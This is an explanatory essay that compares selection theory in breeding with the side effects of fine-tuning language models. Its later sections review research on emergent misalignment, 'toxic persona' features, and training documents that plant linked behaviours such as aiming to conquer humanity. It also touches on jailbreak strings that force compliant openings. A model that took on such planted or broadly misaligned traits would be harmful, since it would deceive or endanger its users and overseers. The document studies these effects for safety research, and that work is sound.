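How long a forecast stays accurate depends on the population and the strength of selection. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, considers the starting variances usually good enough for predicting a few generations ahead but almost useless for the long term. Bohren and colleagues expect forecasts of correlated responses to fail sooner than forecasts of direct ones, because a genetic covariance often combines positive and negative contributions from different genes, and a small change in either set can greatly alter the total.

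An experiment on ducks appears to contradict this, but the researchers calculated their predictions using the flock's records from every generation. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* reports a gain of 4.36 in the selected trait, against a predicted 4.00. Two correlated traits came even closer to their predictions, gaining 4.45 against a predicted 4.53 and 2.79 against 2.60, while a third gained 1.57 against 1.08. The close match supports the researchers' genetic model, but it does not show that anyone could have forecast generation 11 from generation 1.

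### Pulling linked traits apart

Two traits with a correlated response need not always move together, but some do. The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots along the edge of each wing. When breeders select for the size of one eyespot, all of them change in the same direction, even those on other wing surfaces, according to *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*.

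*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* describes a 2002 experiment in which researchers tried to separate the sizes of two eyespots on the butterfly forewing. They selected one line for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one, and another line for the reverse. Both lines responded clearly.

This result is consistent with Lande's equation. In an invented example, each eyespot has a genetic variance of 0.40 and the genetic correlation between them is 0.8, so their covariance is 0.32. If a breeder applies a selection gradient of 1 to both, each grows by 0.72. With gradients of 1 and −1, one grows by 0.08 and the other shrinks by 0.08. Selection in opposite directions is nine times slower, but it still works because a correlation below 1 leaves some genetic variation in the difference between the traits.

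The researchers took their result as evidence that development does not constrain the wing pattern. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* objects that eyespots change size only through development, so development must be part of why selection worked. Similar efforts to separate the colors of two eyespots have failed, which supports the objection. Size depends mainly on a signal from the eyespot's center, whereas color depends on how the surrounding tissue responds to that signal. A strong correlation in ordinary breeding therefore does not show whether deliberate selection could break the link. Similarly, a developer who wants a warmer model without extra errors would need to know how much warmth and error rate can vary separately.

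### The farm foxes

The best-known story about correlated responses comes from Soviet fur farms. Dmitry Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. In the popular version, ten generations of selection for tameness turned wild foxes into friendly animals with floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, traits also seen in dogs and other domestic animals.

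Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, show that the foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the late 1800s, so they weren't wild. Photographs from the 1920s show people holding and feeding tame foxes there, and a picture of an adult Canadian fox shows white patches and a floppy ear. The Canadian farmers had deliberately selected for white markings.

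The figures for Belyaev's foxes are also less dramatic than the story:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues found no reports of whether these differences were statistically significant. Both populations came from few ancestors, so chance alone could have produced large genetic differences between them. The researchers also found no evidence that tamer foxes within the selected population were more likely to have white patches or curled tails.

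The Canadian history refutes the claim that selection for tameness created these traits from nothing. It does not rule out a correlated response, which requires genetic variation to exist before selection starts. Drift and the missing data on individual foxes are more serious problems for that explanation. The experiment also did not test the equation, because nobody measured the traits' genetic correlations with tameness and used them to calculate how much each trait should change. Some of the changes may not be separate traits. Lord and colleagues suggest that the selected foxes' longer breeding season could result from less stress in captivity.

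Biologists still disagree about whether domestic animals share a common set of traits. In a news article from the Australian National University, Ben Gleeson defends the idea but rejects the usual explanation. He and Laura Wilson attribute the shared traits to several changes in selection under domestication, including less competition between males, rather than to tameness alone.

### Wild populations

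In nature nobody chooses the parents, so biologists have to infer selection from which animals leave more offspring. Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson (2010) argue in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies* that this makes the equation unreliable. The single-trait version requires that no correlated trait affects reproductive success. The multi-trait version allows for such traits, but biologists must have measured all of them, which Morrissey and colleagues consider unlikely in the wild.

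The environment can also create the appearance of selection. Suppose deer on good pasture grow larger and raise more young. If size is heritable, the equation predicts that deer will get larger. But if the pasture caused both the size and the extra young, the large deer may have no special genes for size to pass on. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) list such environmental links among the main obstacles to forecasting evolution in nature, along with statistical methods that long understated the uncertainty. Most of the long-term field studies reviewed in *Selection response in natural populations* did not match the equation's predictions. The chapter's leading explanation is that selection was acting on something other than the trait under study.

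The uncertainty can be large even when biologists include a second trait. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* used the multi-trait equation to estimate how far selection should have shifted the calving date of a red deer population. The estimate was 1.41 days earlier, with a 95 percent interval from 2.70 days earlier to 0.11 days later. The single-trait estimate was almost the same, 1.45 days earlier, because the genetic correlation between calving date and birth weight was weak.

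Morrissey and colleagues recommend wider use of an alternative, the Robertson–Price identity, which sets the expected change in a trait equal to its genetic covariance with relative reproductive success. Biologists can use it without identifying every trait under selection, but it does not show which traits selection favors or what would happen if selection changed.

Fine-tuning falls between these two situations. A developer chooses the training data as deliberately as a breeder chooses parents, but the insecure-code experiments suggest that the developer may not know which traits the data favor.

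## What the equation's terms become in fine-tuning

Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, multiplies the selection pressure on each trait by a table of how the traits change together. Gradient descent gives an equation of the same form if the training objective depends on a model's behavior scores. No published study appears to contain this equation for behavioral traits, but deriving it takes only the chain rule.

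### One training step

Let θ be the list of a model's parameters and z(θ) the list of its behavior scores. The matrix J contains the rate at which each score changes with each parameter, with a row for every behavior and a column for every parameter. Suppose the training objective depends on the parameters only through the scores, and let β be the list of rates at which the objective rises with each score while the others stay constant. Breeders define the selection gradient in the same way, but with reproductive success in place of the objective.

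By the chain rule, the slope of the objective with respect to the parameters is Jᵀβ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Gradient descent moves the parameters along this slope by a step size η:

Δθ = ηJᵀβ

If the step is small, the scores change by J times the change in the parameters:

Δz ≈ JΔθ = ηJJᵀβ

Many optimizers also rescale the step, so that some parameters move further than others for the same slope. If a symmetric matrix C describes the rescaling, then Δθ = ηCJᵀβ and

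Δz ≈ ηJCJᵀβ

Apart from the step size, JCJᵀ takes the place of G in Lande's equation. Its diagonal entries measure how easily training can change each behavior. The off-diagonal entries measure how much two behaviors depend on the same parameters, and they are negative when a typical parameter change raises one behavior and lowers the other.

If genes act additively, G has this structure too. It equals AVAᵀ, where A lists each gene's effect on each trait and V holds the variances and covariances of the genes in the population. A therefore corresponds to J, and V corresponds to C.

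Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) describes a small network trained to predict five traits from 64 genes in 10,000 simulated individuals. The network's derivatives with respect to the genes recovered their additive effects. Where genes interacted, the derivative for one gene depended on which variant of another gene the individual carried, just as J depends on a model's current parameters. The study does not test the formula for fine-tuning, because it takes derivatives with respect to the network's inputs, not its parameters.

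### A model with two parameters

Imagine a model with only two parameters, a and b, and three behaviors. These rates of change are invented:

| Behavior | Change per unit of a | Change per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2 | 1 |
| Agreement with false beliefs | 1 | 2 |
| Terseness | 1 | −2 |

To find an entry of JJᵀ, multiply two rows number by number and add the results. Warmth and agreement give 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The whole matrix is:

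| | Warmth | Agreement | Terseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Terseness | 0 | −3 | 5 |

If training rewards only warmth and η is 0.01, warmth rises by 0.05 and agreement by 0.04. Terseness stays the same because the two parameters' effects on it cancel.

A developer could add a penalty to stop agreement from rising. A gradient of −0.8 on agreement holds it steady, but warmth then rises by only 0.018. The penalty also has a side effect of its own, raising terseness by 0.024, which is more than the intended change in warmth.

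Suppose that training again rewards only warmth, but the optimizer moves b three times as far for the same slope. Warmth rises by 0.07 and agreement by 0.08, while terseness falls by 0.04. Only the optimizer has changed, so the counterpart of G depends on the optimizer as well as the model. The developer chooses C, whereas a breeder has to work with the variation already in the herd.

This model has so few parameters that no small training step can change 4 × warmth − 5 × agreement − 3 × terseness, whatever the objective. This is the equivalent of the genetic constraints that Gaydos and colleagues describe. Real models have billions of parameters and researchers usually score only dozens of behaviors, so exact constraints are unlikely. Some combinations of behaviors could still be very slow to change.

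### The Price equation

G describes variation among animals, but a developer usually fine-tunes one model, which has no variation to select from. To see whether this matters, it helps to start from the Price equation, which George Price derived for any population whose members leave different numbers of offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wδ)

Here z̄ is the mean of a trait, w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number, and δ is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. Cov is the covariance and E is the average over the population.

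Suppose four equally common strains of bacteria score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a trait and leave 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times the average number of offspring. The covariance between the trait and relative offspring number is 1. If offspring match their parents, the mean score rises from 5 to 6. If offspring always score 0.5 lower than their parents, it rises only to 5.5. The same strains score 6, 5, 3 and 2 on a second trait, which has a covariance of −0.7 with relative offspring number. If offspring match their parents on this trait, its mean falls from 4 to 3.3, even if the trait has no effect on reproduction.

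Animals that reproduce sexually do not pass on their traits whole, so the Robertson–Price identity (also called Robertson's covariance theorem) uses the covariance of reproductive success with breeding values rather than trait values. If reproductive success is linearly related to the traits, this covariance equals G multiplied by the slopes, β, which gives Lande's equation.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to write natural selection and many learning algorithms in one form:

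Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters, and M is a matrix that rescales f. The bias, b, includes other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, and Mf is the change given by Lande's equation if the traits are fully inherited. For gradient descent, M is the step size multiplied by the identity matrix, which leaves the direction of f unchanged.

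Frank moves from a population to a single model by letting the population narrow to a point. The regression slopes then become ordinary gradients, and M describes geometry, specifically how far a given force moves each parameter. Ten years earlier, Frank's *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) had left a deeper unification of selection and learning as an open problem.

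The formula is good evidence that the resemblance between breeding and training is more than a loose analogy, but not that side effects are predictable. Frank calls it a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis, so no experiment could contradict it. It also describes only parameters, so forecasting behaviors requires J as well.

### What the population could be

One candidate for the population is the group of answers that a model samples in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares the rewards of these answers, but they all come from the same parameters and differ only through random token choices. They resemble clones raised in different conditions. A breeder who selected among clones would get no response to selection, because the heritability is zero. GRPO does get a response, because the gradient gives the change in parameters that makes a particular answer more likely.

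If a model could adjust the probability of every answer separately, a small training step on one prompt would change the average warmth of its answers to that prompt in proportion to the covariance between warmth and reward among those answers, as in Robertson's theorem. Its answers to other prompts would not change, so training could have no side effects on them.

In a real model, training on one prompt can change the outputs for others because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes the change from one training step as an average over sampled answers, with each answer's reward multiplied by a measure of how training on that answer affects other outputs. Sampled answers can therefore help show which behaviors the reward favors, but the variation among them cannot be used in place of G.

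Randomly perturbed copies of the model are a much closer match. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used such copies to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each iteration they made 30 copies, added random noise to every parameter of each copy and scored the copies on a task. They then standardized the scores, averaged the copies' noise weighted by those scores, and added a multiple of that average to the original parameters.

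Standardized scores average zero, so this weighted average is the covariance between parameter changes and performance. This is Robertson's theorem applied to parameters. For small noise with variance σ², the copies' behaviors have covariance matrix σ²JJᵀ. Evolution strategies and plain gradient descent therefore have the same counterpart of G, apart from scale.

Qiu and colleagues also made every copy choose its most probable token at each point, so all differences in score came from the parameters. In a breeder's terms, the environment contributed no variance. Selection can use up the variation in a herd, but this method restores variation by adding fresh noise at every iteration. On an arithmetic puzzle, it raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the better of two GRPO settings.

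With only 30 copies, chance has a large effect, as it does in a small herd. In one small update, chance would typically move a behavior that is unrelated to the rewarded one, but just as easy to change, by about 1/√30, or 18 percent, of the expected change in the rewarded behavior. Over 100 updates toward the same goal, the chance movements would partly cancel and the figure would fall to about 2 percent. Weak correlated responses would therefore be hard to see early on, much as Clayton and colleagues found with fruit-fly bristles.

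Measured side effects of evolution strategies look larger than this calculation suggests. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did in the same number of updates, and that the model progressively lost earlier skills. The researchers tracked only one earlier skill while training on one puzzle.

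*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO on a sequence of tasks. On other tasks, the average shift in a model's output probabilities was 53 percent of the shift on the trained task with evolution strategies, and 23 percent with GRPO. The figure for evolution strategies varied widely between runs, and in an earlier single-task experiment that the paper cites, evolution strategies changed the outputs less than GRPO did. Still, training on mathematics shifted the chemistry outputs by 0.62 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO. A formula for small steps may miss much of the effect when the parameters move so far.

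A researcher could also treat a collection of fine-tuned models as a population, score them all, and calculate how their behaviors vary together, but the resulting covariance matrix is generally not G. Suppose developers make many copies of the two-parameter model and fine-tune each with random rewards and penalties on the three behaviors. The covariance matrix of the resulting changes is proportional to JJᵀ multiplied by itself. Rewarding warmth has no effect on terseness, and rewarding terseness has no effect on warmth, but the two have a correlation of −0.32 across the collection because training on agreement moves them in opposite directions.

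In real collections of fine-tuned models, the correlations between traits also depend on which datasets people chose. If every warmth dataset contains flattery, the two traits will appear linked across the models, but the link may come from the data alone. Developers also rarely select the best models from a collection and combine them, as a breeder would. They usually return to the original model for the next experiment.

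The last possibility is that there is no population, and the optimizer's geometry, C, takes the place of genetic variation. This is the most accurate description of ordinary fine-tuning. It also shows that a forecast needs only the entries of JCJᵀ, not a population. Even if training uses no perturbed copies, they could still be used to measure those entries.

### Tangent kernels and influence functions

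Machine-learning researchers already use a matrix of this kind, the neural tangent kernel, which is JJᵀ with a model's individual outputs in place of behavior scores. Its entry for two inputs measures how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other. A behavior score summarizes outputs on many prompts, so its entries in JJᵀ are weighted sums of kernel entries.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too often, restates a version that Ren and Sutherland published in 2024. After one step of training on a prompt, the change in a model's log-probabilities on another prompt is approximately a product of three matrices. One is the kernel. Another, labeled G, is the gradient of the error on the training example, so it corresponds to β, not the breeders' G. The third turns the network's raw outputs into log-probabilities.

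The kernel can forecast a whole training run only if it stays roughly the same throughout, as breeders assume G does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found it relatively stable in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. For language models, *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

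*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel's size changed during fine-tuning, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99, where 1 means that the two are exactly proportional. If this holds more widely, forecasts of direction should stay accurate longer than forecasts of size.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks, mostly with 16 or 64 training examples per label. In eight tasks, the kernel consistently stayed similar during fine-tuning and a linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement, as the kernel theory requires. The theory worked best when a prompt turned the task into a natural fill-in-the-blank sentence, which the original model could already partly complete.

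These were classification tasks on a small model from 2019, a very different setting from a chat model that takes on a new persona. Malladi and colleagues also prove that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged, provided that training follows the kernel theory and uses plain gradient descent. This result applies more directly to the experiments on side effects, since many of them used LoRA.

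An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had more weight. The usual formula multiplies the output's gradient by the inverse curvature of the loss and then by the example's gradient. Apart from sign, this is JCJᵀ with the inverse curvature as C, so parameters move furthest where moving them harms performance on the training data least. Calculating the curvature of a large model takes a lot of computation. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) avoids this by fine-tuning on one example and measuring the effect on others.

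### Susceptibilities from nearby models

Susceptibilities come closest to Robertson's theorem. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a susceptibility as the rate at which a quantity measured in a model changes when the training data shift slightly. They estimate it without retraining on the shifted data. Starting from the trained model, they take many small, noisy training steps while pulling the parameters back toward their original values, and record the parameters along the way. This gives them many slightly different models that all fit the original data fairly well.

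Now suppose the data include more of some example. Models in the cloud that predict the example well should count for more, and those that predict it badly should count for less. The average of the measured quantity, φ, then shifts in proportion to

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is a model's error on the added example minus its error on the original data. Low error plays the part of reproductive success, so this is Robertson's theorem with a minus sign. For small variations near a well-trained model, the covariance of the cloud's parameters is roughly the inverse curvature of the loss, as in an influence function.

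Baker and colleagues applied the method to a 3-million-parameter model and measured how its components responded to different kinds of text. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used it to change a 9-billion-parameter reward model that was biased toward long and heavily formatted answers.

The researchers measured its errors on three kinds of comparisons: easy ones, where the better answer was longer or more formatted; hard ones, where the worse answer was longer or more formatted; and neutral ones. They calculated how 74,508 training examples would affect each kind of error, then solved the equation backward for the weights that would reduce errors on hard comparisons and increase them on easy ones. *Patterning* (2026) had introduced this method on small models.

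After the researchers retrained the model with these weights, accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent and accuracy on easy ones fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent, both as intended. Accuracy on neutral comparisons fell by 1.5 percentage points, although the researchers had aimed for slightly lower error. The method did not predict the sizes of these changes, because the researchers chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trying several options. The weights were also too large to guarantee a linear response. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those examples.

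The experiment also had a large side effect. On easy comparisons between answering and refusing a harmless request, the model's accuracy at preferring the answer fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to a small group of training examples in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The calculation could not predict this loss because their three error measures combined all subjects. Breeders face the same problem when they leave a correlated trait out of G.

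When the researchers measured five subject areas separately, the overall loss on easy comparisons shrank from 14.0 to 5.6 points, and the gain on hard ones shrank from 14.2 to 10.2. However, accuracy on another benchmark fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

### Where the match fails

The derivation holds for small steps. Over a longer run, J changes as the parameters change, and the effects of successive steps need not add linearly. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and this bound grows with training time. Penalizing movement away from the original parameters keeps the two closer, but too strong a penalty can make fine-tuning less effective. In Malladi and colleagues' study, some tasks passed the test for kernel stability but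 failed the one for linearity, so a stable kernel does not guarantee that the linear approximation holds.

Adaptive optimizers cause a different problem. Adam, which is commonly used to train language models, rescales each parameter's step using its recent gradients, so C depends on the training data and is not available beforehand. Malladi and colleagues explain that early in training, Adam behaves as if it used only the sign of each gradient. In the two-parameter model, rewarding warmth would then raise warmth and agreement by 0.03 each and lower terseness by 0.01. Doubling the reward would not change these responses, whereas in Lande's equation it would double them. The penalty that held agreement steady under plain gradient descent would now lower it by 0.01. The matrix can also lose its symmetry. For later training with large batches, Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that no kernel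 describes Adam in general.

Fine-tuning has no inheritance. Unlike a calf, which inherits only part of its parents' advantage, a model keeps every parameter change until further training alters it. Heritability therefore has no natural counterpart when there is only one model. The selection differential has none either, because nobody has chosen any parents. Gradient descent also has no equivalent of recombination, the exchange between chromosomes that weakens some genetic correlations.

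The most serious difference is that the derivation assumes training rewards the listed behaviors, while supervised fine-tuning rewards the exact words of the example answers. If g is the gradient of that objective with respect to the parameters, the scores change by ηJCg, which does not contain β.

Suppose training the two-parameter model on a list of bird names raises b by 0.01. Warmth then rises by 0.01, agreement rises by 0.02 and terseness falls by 0.02. Lande's form can reproduce these numbers exactly, with a gradient of 2/3 on agreement and −1/3 on warmth. Other gradients would fit equally well, and none of them corresponds to anything the developer rewarded.

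For any small training step, someone who has already measured the changes can find a β that reproduces them, so a good fit after the fact is no evidence for the equation. Breeders avoid this problem by calculating β from the chosen parents before the offspring are born. To forecast the side effects of fine-tuning, a researcher would have to estimate β from the training data and the original model, without looking at the fine-tuned one.

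## Pleiotropy: one change that moves several behaviors

The matrix JCJᵀ measures how strongly training links two behaviors, but not what causes the link. The cause affects how long the link will last and whether a developer can break it. In breeding, a genetic correlation can come from pleiotropy, linkage disequilibrium or one trait's effect on another. Each has a possible counterpart in language models.

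### How genes link traits

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, rarely ties two traits together completely. Genes usually differ in how much they affect each trait relative to the other, so selection can still move the two traits in opposite directions, though slowly, as it did with the sizes of butterfly eyespots.

Linkage disequilibrium is a tendency for particular variants of separate genes to occur together. Suppose some of a herd's founders carried both a variant of one gene that raises milk yield and a variant of another that produces white markings, and the rest carried neither. Yield and markings will be correlated in their descendants, although no gene affects both. Selection for high yield and few markings makes slow progress at first, then speeds up as recombination separates the variants. Even without selection, if the two genes separate in 10 percent of eggs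 and sperm, random mating leaves 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the association after ten generations.

One trait can also cause another. Larger animals need more food, so any gene that affects size also affects food intake. A breeder who wants large animals that eat little has to rely on genes that affect food intake in some other way, such as by changing digestion.

In a language model, the counterpart of pleiotropy is one internal change that strengthens several behaviors. The closest counterpart of linkage disequilibrium is training text that pairs two otherwise unrelated behaviors. One behavior can also cause another within a single answer. A model that agrees that London is the capital of France makes a factual error by agreeing, so no training could remove the error and keep the agreement. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar case. Some nonsensical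 strings make a model begin its answer to a harmful request with words like "Sure, here's", and the model then tends to comply in the rest of the answer.

### Evidence for a shared cause

Researchers can test whether behaviors share an internal cause by changing a model's activations and seeing which behaviors change together. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a steering vector for misalignment from a misaligned model's aligned and misaligned answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and that removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

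Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found several directions with this kind of effect in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, then picked the 1,000 features out of 2.1 million whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

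The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though measured misalignment was still zero. This is evidence that the 75 percent threshold for insecure code is partly a result of how misalignment was measured.

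The ten features did not all have the same effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different training datasets activated different combinations of features and produced different kinds of misbehavior. For example, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The features look more like several pleiotropic genes with overlapping effects than a single gene for misalignment.

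Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in aligned models and lowered it to near normal in misaligned ones. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The features may well predate fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits such as evil) appeared early in the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and then stayed stable.

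In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a shared cause before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. From the differences in activations, Nadaf derived a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

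Removing the shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But removing the shared directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. The narrow and broad behaviors may depend on the same directions, as in strict pleiotropy, or the model may have learned too little from the data to have any side effects.

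### The persona selection model

Wang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters most likely to give it, along with their other traits. Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, generalize this idea into what they call the persona selection model. In their view, a training example makes a chat model more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

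As an invented example, suppose a model gives a careful character a weight of 0.9 and a malicious one a weight of 0.1. When asked for ordinary code, the careful character writes insecure code 10 percent of the time and the malicious one 90 percent. Training on one insecure answer multiplies each character's weight by its probability of writing insecure code. Both products are 0.09, so each weight becomes 0.5 after rescaling them to sum to 1. A second insecure answer raises the malicious character's weight to 0.9.

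If the malicious character gives harmful answers to 60 percent of unrelated questions and the careful one never does, the model's rate of harmful answers rises from 6 to 30 to 54 percent. But if the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so their weights stay the same and there is no side effect. This matches the control experiment by Betley and colleagues.

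In this example, the characters serve as the population that a single model would otherwise lack. If w is a character's probability of giving the training answer, divided by the average probability, and z is its rate of harmful answers, then Cov(w, z) is 0.24. This equals the first rise in the average rate of harmful answers, from 6 to 30 percent, so the Price equation holds with characters in place of animals.

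Lande's equation also works here one step at a time, but G must be updated after each step. The covariance between writing insecure code and giving harmful answers starts at 0.043 and rises to 0.12 after one example. Using the starting covariance for the second step would predict a rise in harmful answers of 9 percentage points instead of 24. Real fine-tuning does not literally multiply weights this way, and nobody has a list of the characters in a model, but the example shows why side effects might accelerate partway through training.

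Developers can also use the persona selection model to make predictions before training. Suppose a developer wants a language model to keep its hidden instructions private. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to deny knowing them would make it more willing to lie in general, so they recommend training it to reply that it cannot share them.

Other predictions are less definite. Insecure code could come from someone malicious, careless or joking, and these characters have different side effects. Unless researchers can estimate beforehand how much weight each character gets, the account can explain several outcomes equally well. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the account explains. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed later, which would make the evidence for personas look stronger than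 it is.

### Links created by documents

If personas link behaviors because the behaviors appear together in text, writing new text should create new links. For *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm and colleagues invented three characters, each with a pair of behaviors, and generated 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They trained models on these documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviors.

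A character called Ducky, for example, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone made the models discourage friendships, but the two together did, even though the fine-tuning only taught the models to explain science like a rubber duck. Across the three characters and two models (Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B), the untargeted behavior appeared in 23 to 93 percent of answers to questions that tested for it.

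The link was specific to the behavior in the documents, so generic drift can't explain the result. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to explain science like Mickey Mouse or a classroom teacher, it discouraged friendships in 0 or 4 percent of its answers. Across all three characters, fine-tuning on similar behaviors led to the second behavior in 0 to 10 percent of answers, compared with 49 to 93 percent for the behavior in the documents.

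Links could also form chains. The researchers added documents that paired each character's second behavior, B, with a new one, C, and used a judge model to check that no document described A and C together. Fine-tuning on A then brought out both B and C. In a separate experiment with the original documents, they fine-tuned on B and measured A:

| Behavior A | Behavior B | Behavior C | C after training on A | A after training on B |
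|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | Names Gumi as its favorite city | 100% | 100% |
| Is interested in quantum physics | Aims to conquer humanity | Calls for a giant structure around the star Polaris | 71% | 97% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | Recommends whisky as a gift for classmates | 64% | 0% |

The answers that discouraged friendships were written in an ordinary style, so training on them may have taught the model not to talk like a rubber duck, which would explain the zero for Ducky.

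Two traits that are each genetically correlated with a third are not necessarily correlated with each other. If traits A and B have a genetic correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.28 to 1, so a breeder would have to measure it. A developer can't assume that two behaviors are unrelated just because no document mentions both.

The instructions for generating the owl documents included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The quantum physics documents gave conquering humanity as the reason for the interest in quantum physics. The models may therefore have learned a stated rule or motive, so the experiments do not show how strong a link would form between behaviors that merely tend to occur together. The rule about other animals also makes the low rates for cats and eagles less surprising.

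Steering offers some evidence about how the link works. After Qwen had trained on the documents, adding a steering vector for behavior A also brought out B, in up to 60 to 90 percent of answers depending on the character. Overlap between the vectors for A and B could have caused this, but B still appeared in up to 60 to 80 percent of answers after the researchers removed that overlap from the vector for A. These are the highest rates from many combinations of layer and strength, each tested on only ten questions, so they probably overstate the typical effect. Still, they suggest that two behaviors can be linked even when their steering vectors don't overlap. Behavior A might activate the model's knowledge of the character, which then brings out B.

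This kind of link starts out like linkage disequilibrium, since the two behaviors have no connection until the documents pair them. But there is no recombination to break the link, so it would presumably last until further training changed it.

### Separating linked behaviors

When the researchers knew to expect the second behavior, B, they could prevent it by training the models against it before fine-tuning them on A. Afterward, A appeared in at least 98 percent of answers and B in none. Developers rarely know what to expect, because the side effects that worry them most are ones they have not thought of.

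For emergent misalignment, a narrow solution exists but is harder to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) that models learn general misalignment more efficiently and stably than misalignment confined to one subject. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by training on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better alignment on other subjects for the same success in learning the advice.

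Stopping training early may work better. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that broad misalignment appeared late in training, after models had nearly finished learning the intended task. Stopping before then eliminated the misalignment and kept an average of 93 percent of task performance. Task learning and misalignment were harder to separate in medical training, where stopping early kept models from becoming generally untruthful in only 67 percent of cases.

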